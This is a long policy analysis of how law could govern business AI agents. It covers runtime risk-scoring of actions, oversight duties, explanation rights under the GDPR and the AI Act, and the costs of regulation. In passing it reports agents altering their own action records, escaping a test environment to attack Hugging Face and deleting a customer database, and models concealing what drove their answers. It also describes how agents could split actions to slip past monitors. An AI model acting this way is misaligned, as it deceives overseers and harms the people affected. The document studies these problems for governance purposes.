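3. Each rule produces a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break that rule. The rule can use the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed action and a shared record of what the company's other agents have done.
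4. The software combines the numbers into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)..., assuming that the rules are independent.
5. Depending on the result, the software lets the action proceed, pauses the run or blocks the action and ends the task. During a pause, it can ask a person to decide.
6. It records the action, the scores and the decision.

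Suppose the claims agent has opened a hospital letter, which the insurer rates 3 out of 5 for sensitivity, and is about to send files to the fraud-score company. The rule on outside transfers scores this at 3/5, or 0.6. Another rule, which grows stricter as a run gets longer, scores it at 0.1. The combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. If the insurer has set the software to pause at 0.5, a supervisor sees the request and the reason for the pause. If the agent had opened nothing sensitive, the score would have been 0.1 and the agent would have sent the files without interrupting anyone.

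Human approval is therefore one of the software's tools, and the rules determine when a person sees a request and what information comes with it. The rules always give the same answer for the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun them to check an old decision. Anthropic's automated check uses an AI model instead of fixed rules. Its 89% result suggests that software can screen actions better than tired people can, but it is not a test of this proposal.

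*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product it uses as an example. The product's scores indicate how serious a concern is, not how likely a violation is, because nobody has enough labelled data to calibrate them. The formula that combines the rules' scores turns ten scores of 0.1 into 0.65, so the software might stop an action that no single rule treats as a serious concern.

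The proposal also assumes that agents do not plan ways to avoid the rules. The paper calls this reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but by July some of OpenAI's agents were altering records of their own actions. An agent that learned which steps raise its score could take a series of steps that each look harmless. If the insurer labels the hospital letter as an invoice, the transfer rule gives 0 and the supervisor never sees the request.

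### What a statute would have to specify

A law that only tells a company to appoint an overseer leaves out nearly everything on which the result depends. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring competent overseers with authority, but it sets neither a minimum catch rate nor a maximum workload. A more effective statute would have to settle at least these points:

- **Which actions wait for a person.** Approval should cover actions that are hard to undo or seriously affect someone, such as a refusal or the deletion of live data. If nobody responds, the action should stay on hold.
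- **What the overseer sees.** The request should come with the relevant evidence and the earlier steps that make it risky, in a form that the person can check in the time available.
- **How much one person reviews.** The company should set a maximum workload, based on tests of how quickly accuracy falls.
- **What the overseer can change.** They need the power to stop the agent and reverse its decisions where possible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system must not harm their career because it slows the work down.
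- **Who sets the limits.** A named manager should justify the agent's permissions and stopping conditions before it starts, and review them at fixed intervals.

Companies could comply with all five on paper, so the statute should also require evidence that the oversight works. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, government agencies justify using it and show empirical support for the planned form of oversight, and that the public then review and approve the plan. Requiring public approval whenever an insurer buys an agent would be excessive, but the evidence requirement would suit private companies too.

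Anthropic's experiment suggests that a company can test overseers by occasionally inserting a harmful request that will never take effect and checking whether they refuse it. Airport security services already test their staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The company should also count how often overseers stop harmless requests, since someone who refuses everything would pass the test.

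Estimating an overseer's catch rate precisely takes many test requests. If an overseer catches 9 out of 10, the true rate might be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. A small company could not run 100 tests on each employee every month, but it could pool results across its staff, or rely on the provider's tests if its own staff work under similar conditions.

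An agent that rejects job applicants needs a different pass mark from one that books meeting rooms. The statute could let regulators set the mark for each type of use and require companies to report their test results to the regulators. A company whose overseers fail would then have to reduce their workload, remove some of the agent's permissions or stop using it for that task. Retraining the overseers should be enough only if a new test shows that it worked.

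## Can an agent's decision be explained to the person it affects?

Even an overseer who passes every test will miss some wrong refusals, and the customer is then usually the only person likely to object. To object effectively, the customer has to know why the insurer refused. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of many automated decisions, and US law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under both, the explanation must be true, which is hard to guarantee when a language model makes the decision, but it doesn't have to describe how the model computes its output.

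### Three things people call an explanation

Suppose the customer with water damage asks why the insurer's agent refused the claim. One possible answer describes the computation. A language model produces each word by passing numbers through billions of adjustable weights, and researchers can trace only some of this process. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the short prompts they had tried. The customer could not use such an account even if it were complete.

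The insurer could also explain the decision by listing the agent's steps, which it can copy from its log. An investigator would find the list useful, but a customer who read all 40 calls might still not know which ones affected the decision.

To contest the refusal, the customer needs to know which rule the insurer applied and which facts it relied on. For example, the policy excludes slow leaks, and the insurer believes that this leak was slow. The customer can respond with a plumber's invoice for repairing a burst pipe.

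These answers can conflict. The letter might give the slow leak as the reason, even though the agent would have paid without the fraud score.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to the claims agent even though the AI Act does not treat the agent as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing to pay under an insurance contract probably qualifies.

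Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The exceptions are much narrower for health data. If the agent based its refusal partly on the customer's hospital letter, the insurer would generally need explicit consent or a law that permits this in the public interest.

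Article 15(1)(h) lets the customer ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Lawyers argued for years about whether this covered explaining an individual result, because the GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in its preamble. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have largely settled the matter.

The earlier ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score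 led to refusal "in almost all cases". If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, only the bank would have had to explain the decision, and the bank did not understand the score.

The same reasoning could help the insurance customer. If the insurer refuses nearly every claim with a fraud score above 80, the fraud-score company is arguably making the decision, and the customer could ask that company for an explanation. If the agent weighs the score against other evidence, the insurer makes the decision and must explain it, though it may not know how the company calculated the score.

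Adding an employee at the end of the process does not necessarily remove these rights. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber used software to block drivers it suspected of fraud. Whether or not a person took part in the decision, the customer can also ask for a copy of their personal data, which would normally include the score.

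### What the explanation has to contain

In the case behind the later ruling, a phone company in Austria refused a customer a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed, however, suggested that her credit was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight.

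In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found that a person affected by an automated decision has a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. However complex the system is, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

The Court also held that a company cannot comply just by handing over a formula or algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An insurer that sent its customer only the full log of 40 tool calls would therefore fail this standard. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

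An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted much more, including the mathematical formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's score. The expert thought this information was needed to check that the explanation was accurate. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's demands as a minimum, so a customer can receive a clear explanation without being able to check whether it is true.

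A company also cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that EU law overrides a national rule that generally denies access when it would reveal a trade secret. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but more than five years later another court was still asking what the company had to do.

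### Has the EU changed Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, but as of early December 2026 the amendment has not been adopted. It is separate from the AI Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The amendment would present Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a business use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

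The Council, which represents the member states, seemed unwilling to go that far. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expected Parliament's position in February. The existing Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it apply until the two institutions agree on a final text and it takes effect.

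### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

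Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after genuinely considering an agent's ranking, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR but could have one under Article 86. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists Article 22 among the rules that recruitment agents trigger.

The right does not cover the home insurance claim, which falls outside Annex III. It also excludes critical infrastructure, applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and allows exceptions in EU or national law. It sets no deadline for the explanation. The AI Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to 15 million euros leaves out Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring it depends mainly on national law. By contrast, a company that ignores a person's rights under the GDPR can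 be fined up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The starting date of Article 86 is also slightly unclear. Applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027, because it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply to Annex III uses until then. But Article 86 is outside the chapter containing the duties that the AI Omnibus postponed, so a rejected applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026.

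### Spain's guidance on agents

In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance titled *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. It treats an agent as a means of processing personal data, so a business that uses one has the same GDPR duties as it would with other software. The guidance discusses Article 22 separately from other automated actions, and includes explainability, traceability and human intervention among the measures a business could adopt. It lists shifting all responsibility to human supervisors as a threat.

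The AEPD also identifies unrepeatable behaviour as a vulnerability of agents. If an insurer's agent refuses a claim on Monday and approves an identical one on Tuesday, the insurer cannot truthfully explain the refusal to the customer as the result of a fixed rule. The AEPD's measures include mechanisms to make an agent's behaviour more repeatable.

The guidance also adopts a "rule of 2", which *AI Agents Under EU Law* summarises. Without human oversight, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action that affects people. The claims agent does all three, since it reads whatever customers send, opens hospital letters and refuses claims. The insurer could keep the hospital letters away from it or have a person decide each refusal. The second option would also make refusals easier to explain, because that person could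 give their reasons.

### The reasons a US lender must give

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

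The commentary also describes a way to find the main reasons behind a traditional credit score. Suppose a lender requires 100 points, and an applicant gets 15 for payment history, 25 for income and 22 for time in their job, for a total of 62. Applicants who only just pass get an average of 45, 35 and 20 on the same factors. The applicant is 30 points below that average on payment history, 10 below on income and 2 above on time in their job. The lender should give payment history as the main reason, followed by income.

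This works because the score is a sum of the points assigned to each factor. A language model that reads a loan application as text doesn't assign points, so the lender has to identify the main reasons another way. The rule applies even if the lender's software makes this difficult.

### Does the model's written reasoning explain the result?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but this text is only part of the process that produces the result. It can affect the result, because the model produces each new word partly from the words it has already written. The model's internal computation can also use information that never appears in the text, and some providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning. The text can therefore be incomplete even though it looks like an explanation, with plain language and facts from the file that lead to the result.

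Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting something that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

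In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

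In another 2025 experiment, closer to an agent's office work, Karvonen and Marks had models screen job applicants (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*). When given realistic details about the employer, the models invited some demographic groups to interview up to 12 percentage points more often than others, and their written reasoning gave no sign of the difference.

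METR offered some reassuring evidence in August 2025. It argued that hints like Anthropic's were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. When METR gave models hints that took work to use, the models nearly always showed that work. On this view, reasoning text is fairly reliable for hard problems because the model needs the text to solve them. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This weakens METR's argument for current models, and the argument may never have applied to a routine insurance claim.

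Written reasoning is still useful evidence, mainly when it reveals a factor behind the decision. If the claims agent writes that it distrusts claims from a certain postcode, the insurer has a good reason to investigate. If the agent doesn't mention the postcode, that is much weaker evidence that the postcode played no part. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the postcode drove a refusal, and that the agent would mention the postcode in 25% of the refusals it drove and in no others. If the reasoning doesn't mention the postcode, the investigator should still put the chance at 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%.

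### Testing the refused claim by changing one fact

Suppose the insurer's letter refuses the water damage claim because the leak was slow. The insurer can establish from the log that the policy excludes slow leaks, that the photo report at call 12 described the leak as slow, that the agent received a fraud score of 82 at call 31, and that nobody approved the refusal. The stated reason is a real policy term, and some evidence supports it. But the log does not show whether the agent would have paid the claim if the fraud score had been lower.

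The insurer can test that by changing one fact and rerunning the decision many times, just as it would rerun the original case to check whether the refusal was a fluke. It should give the agent the recorded replies from the other programs so that nothing else differs. The table gives hypothetical results.

| Information given to the agent | Refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 90 |
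| Photo report changed to describe a sudden leak | 85 |
| Fraud score changed from 82 to 20 | 12 |
| Both changes | 3 |

Changing the fraud score made a very large difference, but changing the leak produced only a drop from 90 to 85, which could easily be chance. The letter therefore gave a ground the insurer could defend, but probably not the one that mattered most. If the insurer knew this and sent the same letter again, it would be hard to argue that the letter explained the principles "actually applied".

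If either the slow leak or the high score had been enough for a refusal, changing one at a time would have left the number of refusals near 90, and an investigator might have wrongly concluded that neither mattered. The investigator would have had to change both to see their effect. With 10 facts to change or leave alone, there are 1,024 combinations, so the insurer can't test them all and has to choose the plausible ones.

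A changed fact may also contradict the rest of the file. If the insurer changes the report to describe a sudden leak but the photographs still show mould, the agent might refuse the claim because of the inconsistency. The test would then measure the agent's reaction to a suspicious file, not to a sudden leak. To test for discrimination, the insurer would have to change everything that could reveal the customer's background, which might include their name, postcode and writing style.

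Detecting a small effect takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would need nearly 700 runs of each version. That is practical for checking a policy that affects thousands of customers but expensive for a dispute over 4,000 euros. A customer could not run the test without access to the agent and the records.

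Even a perfect set of tests shows only how the agent tends to behave with this file, not why the original run was one of the 90 refusals rather than one of the 10 payments. The insurer's tests also cannot show why the outside company gave a score of 82. That company would have to explain the score or run similar tests itself.

This last gap matters a lot to the customer, because being told that a score of 20 would have led to payment does not help much if they cannot change their score. Suppose the fraud-score company found that three earlier claims at the same address had raised the score, which would otherwise have been 25. If a previous tenant made those claims, the customer has something specific to correct.

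### Is a duty to explain workable?

Critics can argue that a duty to explain forces a company to choose between a true account of the model's computation, which would be incomplete and unreadable, and a readable account that might be false. Agents are even harder to explain because their behaviour varies and other companies hold part of the evidence. Even EIOPA accepts that insurers cannot fully explain some AI systems.

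The Court's rulings answer much of this criticism, because they do not require a full account of the computation. People don't know all the causes of their decisions either. In a 1970s experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right, explained their choice by its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had influenced them. The law still requires officials and lenders to give reasons, because others can check those reasons against the evidence and see whether they are applied consistently. In one respect an agent is easier to examine than a person, because an insurer can have it decide the same case 100 times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a claims handler.

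The duty to explain is harder to meet than its supporters sometimes suggest. Jenkins and colleagues argue that explanations support legal compliance only if they are faithful to the system's behaviour, suit their audience and connect to concrete rights and powers. A fluent letter that blames a slow leak suits its audience and lets the customer appeal, but it is not faithful if the fraud score caused the refusal. The customer could spend weeks proving that the pipe burst suddenly and then be refused again.

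The insurer can solve part of the problem by limiting what the agent decides. The agent could collect the evidence and propose a policy clause, while ordinary software allows a refusal only if specified facts satisfy that clause. The insurer could then truthfully tell the customer which rule the software applied. The agent might still misjudge whether the leak was slow, but the customer would know which fact to dispute. This is harder in hiring, where an employer may want a judgement about the whole application that a short list of rules can't capture.

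Alternatively, a person could decide every proposed refusal afresh from the evidence, preferably before seeing the agent's recommendation. The reasons would then be that person's own, although people don't always fully understand why they decided as they did. This takes longer than approving the agent's letter, but the insurer would need to do it only for refusals.

The risk of fraud is a more serious objection to detailed explanations. If the insurer reveals that it pays claims with a score below 40 and which facts raise the score, dishonest customers can adjust their stories. The insurer could reasonably withhold the exact threshold while still telling the customer about the three earlier claims. If the customer disputes that, a data protection authority or court can examine the withheld information, as the Court's approach to trade secrets already allows.

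## What are the arguments for and against a statutory duty?

An insurer could log every tool call its AI agent makes, test the people who oversee it and give customers the true reasons for a refusal even if no law required it. Supporters of a statutory duty doubt that enough companies will do this voluntarily, since an opponent in court could use the records against them. Critics argue that a duty would cost too much, describe the technology badly or repeat existing law. Several of these objections are much stronger against human oversight than against logging, because logs cost much less than people's time.

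### Evidence that nobody can recreate

A court can order a company to hand over a log, and a legislature can create a right of access years later, but neither helps if nobody kept a record. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar who also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion from agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. Employers can monitor employees, reward good work and enforce contracts, but Kolt argues that these methods might fail with AI agents, which make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. He therefore wants new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and settle who is liable for it.

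A sceptic could answer that OpenAI kept detailed transcripts without any AI law requiring them, and that they did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Some claimants, such as the customer with water damage, also don't need a log. But OpenAI uses its transcripts to train models. The insurer doesn't need to do that, so it has less reason to keep transcripts voluntarily, and a rejected job applicant would struggle to prove a claim without a record.

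People also need records to contest a decision. Critics can fairly say that EU data protection law already gives the insurance customer a right to an explanation, but even a willing insurer cannot give a true one if it kept no record of the fraud score.

### Would companies keep records anyway?

Companies keep logs to repair mistakes, but a log can also raise the damages they expect to pay, by 800 euros a year in the earlier example. The best evidence of what companies disclose voluntarily is the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents.

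| What the public documents showed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| No safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself, as well as its model | 4 |
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

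Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents were empty. Anthropic's Claude Code had information for all eight items, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it for one each. Business products, the kind an insurer would buy, had the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their data support this for public disclosure but are weaker evidence about what companies do in private. A company may test its agent without publishing the results, or give business customers traces that it doesn't advertise. Still, the developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. An insurer comparing two products cannot reward the safer one if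 neither company publishes its tests.

There is less evidence about companies that use agents. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) cites Deloitte figures showing that 75% of organisations intend to deploy agents by 2028, but only 21% have a mature framework for governing them. Deloitte sells advice on such frameworks, so it has an interest in finding a gap. Most companies will probably keep some logs for their own engineers, but it is much less likely that all of them will keep the logs long enough for a lawsuit or open them to outsiders.

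### Careful companies and their competitors

A rule that applies to every company can also protect those that spend money on safety. Suppose two software companies sell claims agents, and one adds a check that costs 50 cents per claim. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would save 50,000 euros by choosing the other product, and might not notice the difference until something went wrong. If the law required the check, the careful company would not lose the sale because of its cost.

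OpenAI made a similar argument in August when it asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers. The company said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026).

But large companies may support rules because smaller rivals will struggle to meet them. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. This is a good reason to examine who bears the cost of a rule, but a rule that prevents harm is still worth having even if its most prominent supporter gains from it.

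### What large developers have asked for

OpenAI had already proposed a federal framework on 3 June in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Its requests became more urgent after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 29 July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told lawmakers in Washington that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

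On 9 September, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's request for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (quoted in The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI also backed four California bills on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. The governor has signed two of them. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in September that the pace of AI development needed to slow down (International Bar Association, 2026).

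OpenAI wants the federal rules to apply mainly to a few large laboratories and to spare startups and small developers, according to *OpenAI called on the US to introduce mandatory safety rules*. That partly answers the complaint about smaller rivals, but an insurer, a hospital or a software company that uses an agent would have no new duties. So the developers' support for regulation is not evidence that they support a duty to log or supervise agents in ordinary business.

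### What would a duty cost?

The most useful official estimates come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the AI Omnibus proposal. It repeats an earlier estimate that documenting one high-risk system and providing the required information costs about 8,000 euros. All the high-risk duties together would cost providers 100 to 500 million euros a year across the EU, plus about 100 million to verify compliance.

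A cost of 8,000 euros is negligible for an insurer with a turnover of 2 billion euros, but for a software company with a turnover of 500,000 euros it is 1.6% of a year's revenue, before paying for testing or oversight. Small businesses therefore have reason to complain, though not necessarily about the duties themselves. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that small and medium-sized businesses asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

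The European Commission estimated in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the AI Omnibus would save 297 to 433 million euros a year. More than half of the higher figure, about 223 million, came from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. But lawmakers kept a weaker version of that duty, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary one, so the real saving is probably smaller than the estimate.

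Postponing the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready was supposed to save another 68 to 204 million euros. The European Commission assumed, based on a survey of companies, that compliance would cost 34% more without standards. Of the companies asked, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20 to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure.

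The Commission seems to have counted the companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Using 80% for the top group and the midpoints for the other two gives 0.2 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35, or 34%. Leaving out the companies that gave no figure raises the average to about 57%. The percentages would fit a sample of only 15 companies, so neither average is reliable. The saving comes from having standards, so it supports finishing the standards more than abolishing the duties.

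None of these estimates separates logging from human oversight, which costs far more. In the earlier storage example, keeping six months of logs for an agent completing 10,000 runs a day cost about 146 dollars a month. Hacker and Holweg worry that logging every step would use an enormous amount of storage and energy, but that is likely only if the log is badly designed. Paying people 40 euros an hour to spend 30 seconds reviewing each of 10,000 actions a day would cost about 1.2 million euros a year. Reviewing only the riskiest 500 a day would cost about 61,000 euros a year.

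Lawmakers could reduce the burden on small businesses by requiring providers to build logging into their products. If this cost a provider 200,000 euros and the product had 5,000 customers, it would add 40 euros per customer. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally offer safeguards as optional modules and leave customers to set them up.

### Can a statute define an agent?

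A definition of an agent might be broad enough to cover a simple program that pays invoices on the first of each month, or too narrow to cover products released next year. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by not defining agents.

Hacker and Holweg considered whether the EU should create a separate category for general-purpose agents, and they give a good argument for it. A coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world would fall outside the AI Act's high-risk uses, and the duties on general-purpose models belong to the model's developer. The company that turned the model into an agent might therefore have very few duties, even though its choice of tools, memory and limits affects how dangerous the agent is.

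They nevertheless see "no major urgency" for reform. They argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the law already covers, and that more duties would burden the many small companies that build agents on other companies' models. They also consider an agent that is largely independent of its model more theoretical than real for now, and would revisit the question when the EU reviews the Act. They wrote this in April, three months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't refute their argument, because the company responsible had developed the models itself.

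Defining agents is less difficult than it can seem. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" by whether a person reviews the action at the time, not by how the program works, so the definition still fits today's products. A statute could also avoid defining agents by attaching its duties to certain actions, as the trading rules do with orders sent to an exchange.

### Does existing law already apply?

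Businesses are responsible for their agents under ordinary law. An insurer that uses an agent carelessly, misleads customers about it or misuses their data cannot defend itself by saying that no statute mentions agents. Besides the AI Act, *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists eight kinds of EU legislation that can apply to an agent's provider, including data protection, cybersecurity and product liability law. In arguing against a new category, Hacker and Holweg rely on several of these, including the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main cybersecurity duties for digital products begin on 11 December 2027.

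US scholars have made similar proposals. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes one that would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. The proposal compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused with the same difficulty in medical malpractice cases. That comparison also supports the case for a statutory duty. Patients can bring malpractice claims partly because doctors and hospitals have to keep medical records, and a person harmed by an agent cannot count on having similar records.

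Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software engineering already restrains agents, perhaps more strongly than the law restrains people. An agent usually works as a client, sending requests to another computer, the server, which can refuse anything the server's owner has not allowed. An agent without the right key therefore cannot open a database, whereas a dishonest employee can ignore an instruction not to open a safe.

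Technical limits work only if somebody has configured the server well. Railway's server accepted the request to delete PocketOS's database, and neither company was under a general legal duty to build in a delay before deletion. Desai and Riedl make a good case for technical limits, and a statute could require them where a mistake would hurt people outside the company.

Existing law is often adequate to decide who should pay for harm, but it is much less reliable at ensuring that evidence exists, and it mostly applies after the harm has happened. An agent can also meet every cybersecurity rule and still refuse a valid claim.

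### Paperwork and false assurance

Companies can satisfy a formal duty without making anyone safer. Knight Capital's signed certificate about its controls did not prevent its trading losses. Green criticizes human oversight policies on similar grounds.

Staufer and colleagues found signs of this among AI agents. Companies that sell agents to businesses tend to define safety as compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists several certifications for its Breeze agents and says that an outside firm tested their security, but does not publish the methods or results. A customer could check every certificate and still not know how often the agents make mistakes. Staufer and colleagues also warn that documents about the underlying model may give buyers and regulators false assurance about the agent built on it.

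The objection is strongest against a duty that only requires a company to appoint an overseer, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. It is weaker against logging, because investigators can use a log to check whether the company did what its paperwork describes. But a company could keep a log that leaves out the facts people later need, so the statute would have to specify some of what the log must contain.

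### Different rules in different places

An international company might have to keep records for six months in the EU, three years in Colorado, four years for job applicants in California and five years in South Korea. The required records differ, but storing everything for five years would cost only about $1,460 a month in the earlier example. Privacy law is a harder problem because it may require the company to delete personal data sooner. Oversight rules are also difficult to combine, since adding a human reviewer can exempt a business in California but not in the EU.

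Companies in Europe and the United States have complained about this. Niestadt reports that business organisations warned the EU in March about overlapping and potentially conflicting duties under the AI Act and industry-specific rules. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to override "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

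State laws can also converge. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes how California, New York and Illinois have moved towards a common baseline for frontier developers, which Congress could later adopt. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". There is little sign of such convergence for agents in ordinary business, where Colorado and California have chosen different tests for when their rules apply. The risk of fragmentation is therefore a weak argument against having any duty, though it does support a national or EU-wide one.

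### Use, capability or permissions

Lawmakers can make a duty depend on what an agent is for, how capable its model is or what the agent has permission to do. The choice largely determines which harms the law covers.

| What triggers the duty | Existing or proposed example | Refused home insurance claim | Deleted customer database | Attack by OpenAI's test agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | EU AI Act's high-risk list | Only if lawmakers list it | Usually not covered | Not covered |
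| Capability | OpenAI's proposal for frontier models | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if the law includes internal testing |
| Permissions | US market access rule for brokers | Covered, if refusing claims is a listed permission | Covered | Uncertain |

A duty that depends on how an agent is used focuses the burden on decisions that matter to people and exempts minor tasks such as booking meeting rooms. But lawmakers have to foresee the important uses, and disputes arise over general-purpose products. A duty that depends on what an agent is capable of spares small businesses and is easy to apply to a few laboratories. But it leaves out most everyday harm, and as models become more efficient, dangerous ones may fall below a threshold based on computing power.

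Under a permissions trigger, duties would begin when a company let software take certain actions without a person approving each one. These actions might include paying more than 1,000 euros, permanently deleting other people's data, refusing someone a job or an insurance payment, and changing who has access to a computer system. An auditor could check these permissions in the company's systems instead of interpreting its advertising. The statute would not need to define intelligence, and an agent that only read files would usually be exempt.

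Companies would try to stay below the limits, for example by splitting a payment of 5,000 euros into ten. The law would have to add up related actions, including those of several agents working together. It would also have to count everything an access key allows, whatever the company meant it for, since PocketOS's agent used a key that the company had created for another purpose. A trigger based on permissions could also miss agents that break out of their test environment. OpenAI intended its test environment to be cut off from the internet, so the agents might have seemed harmless judging by their permissions. A separate duty for developers of highly capable models would cover such agents.

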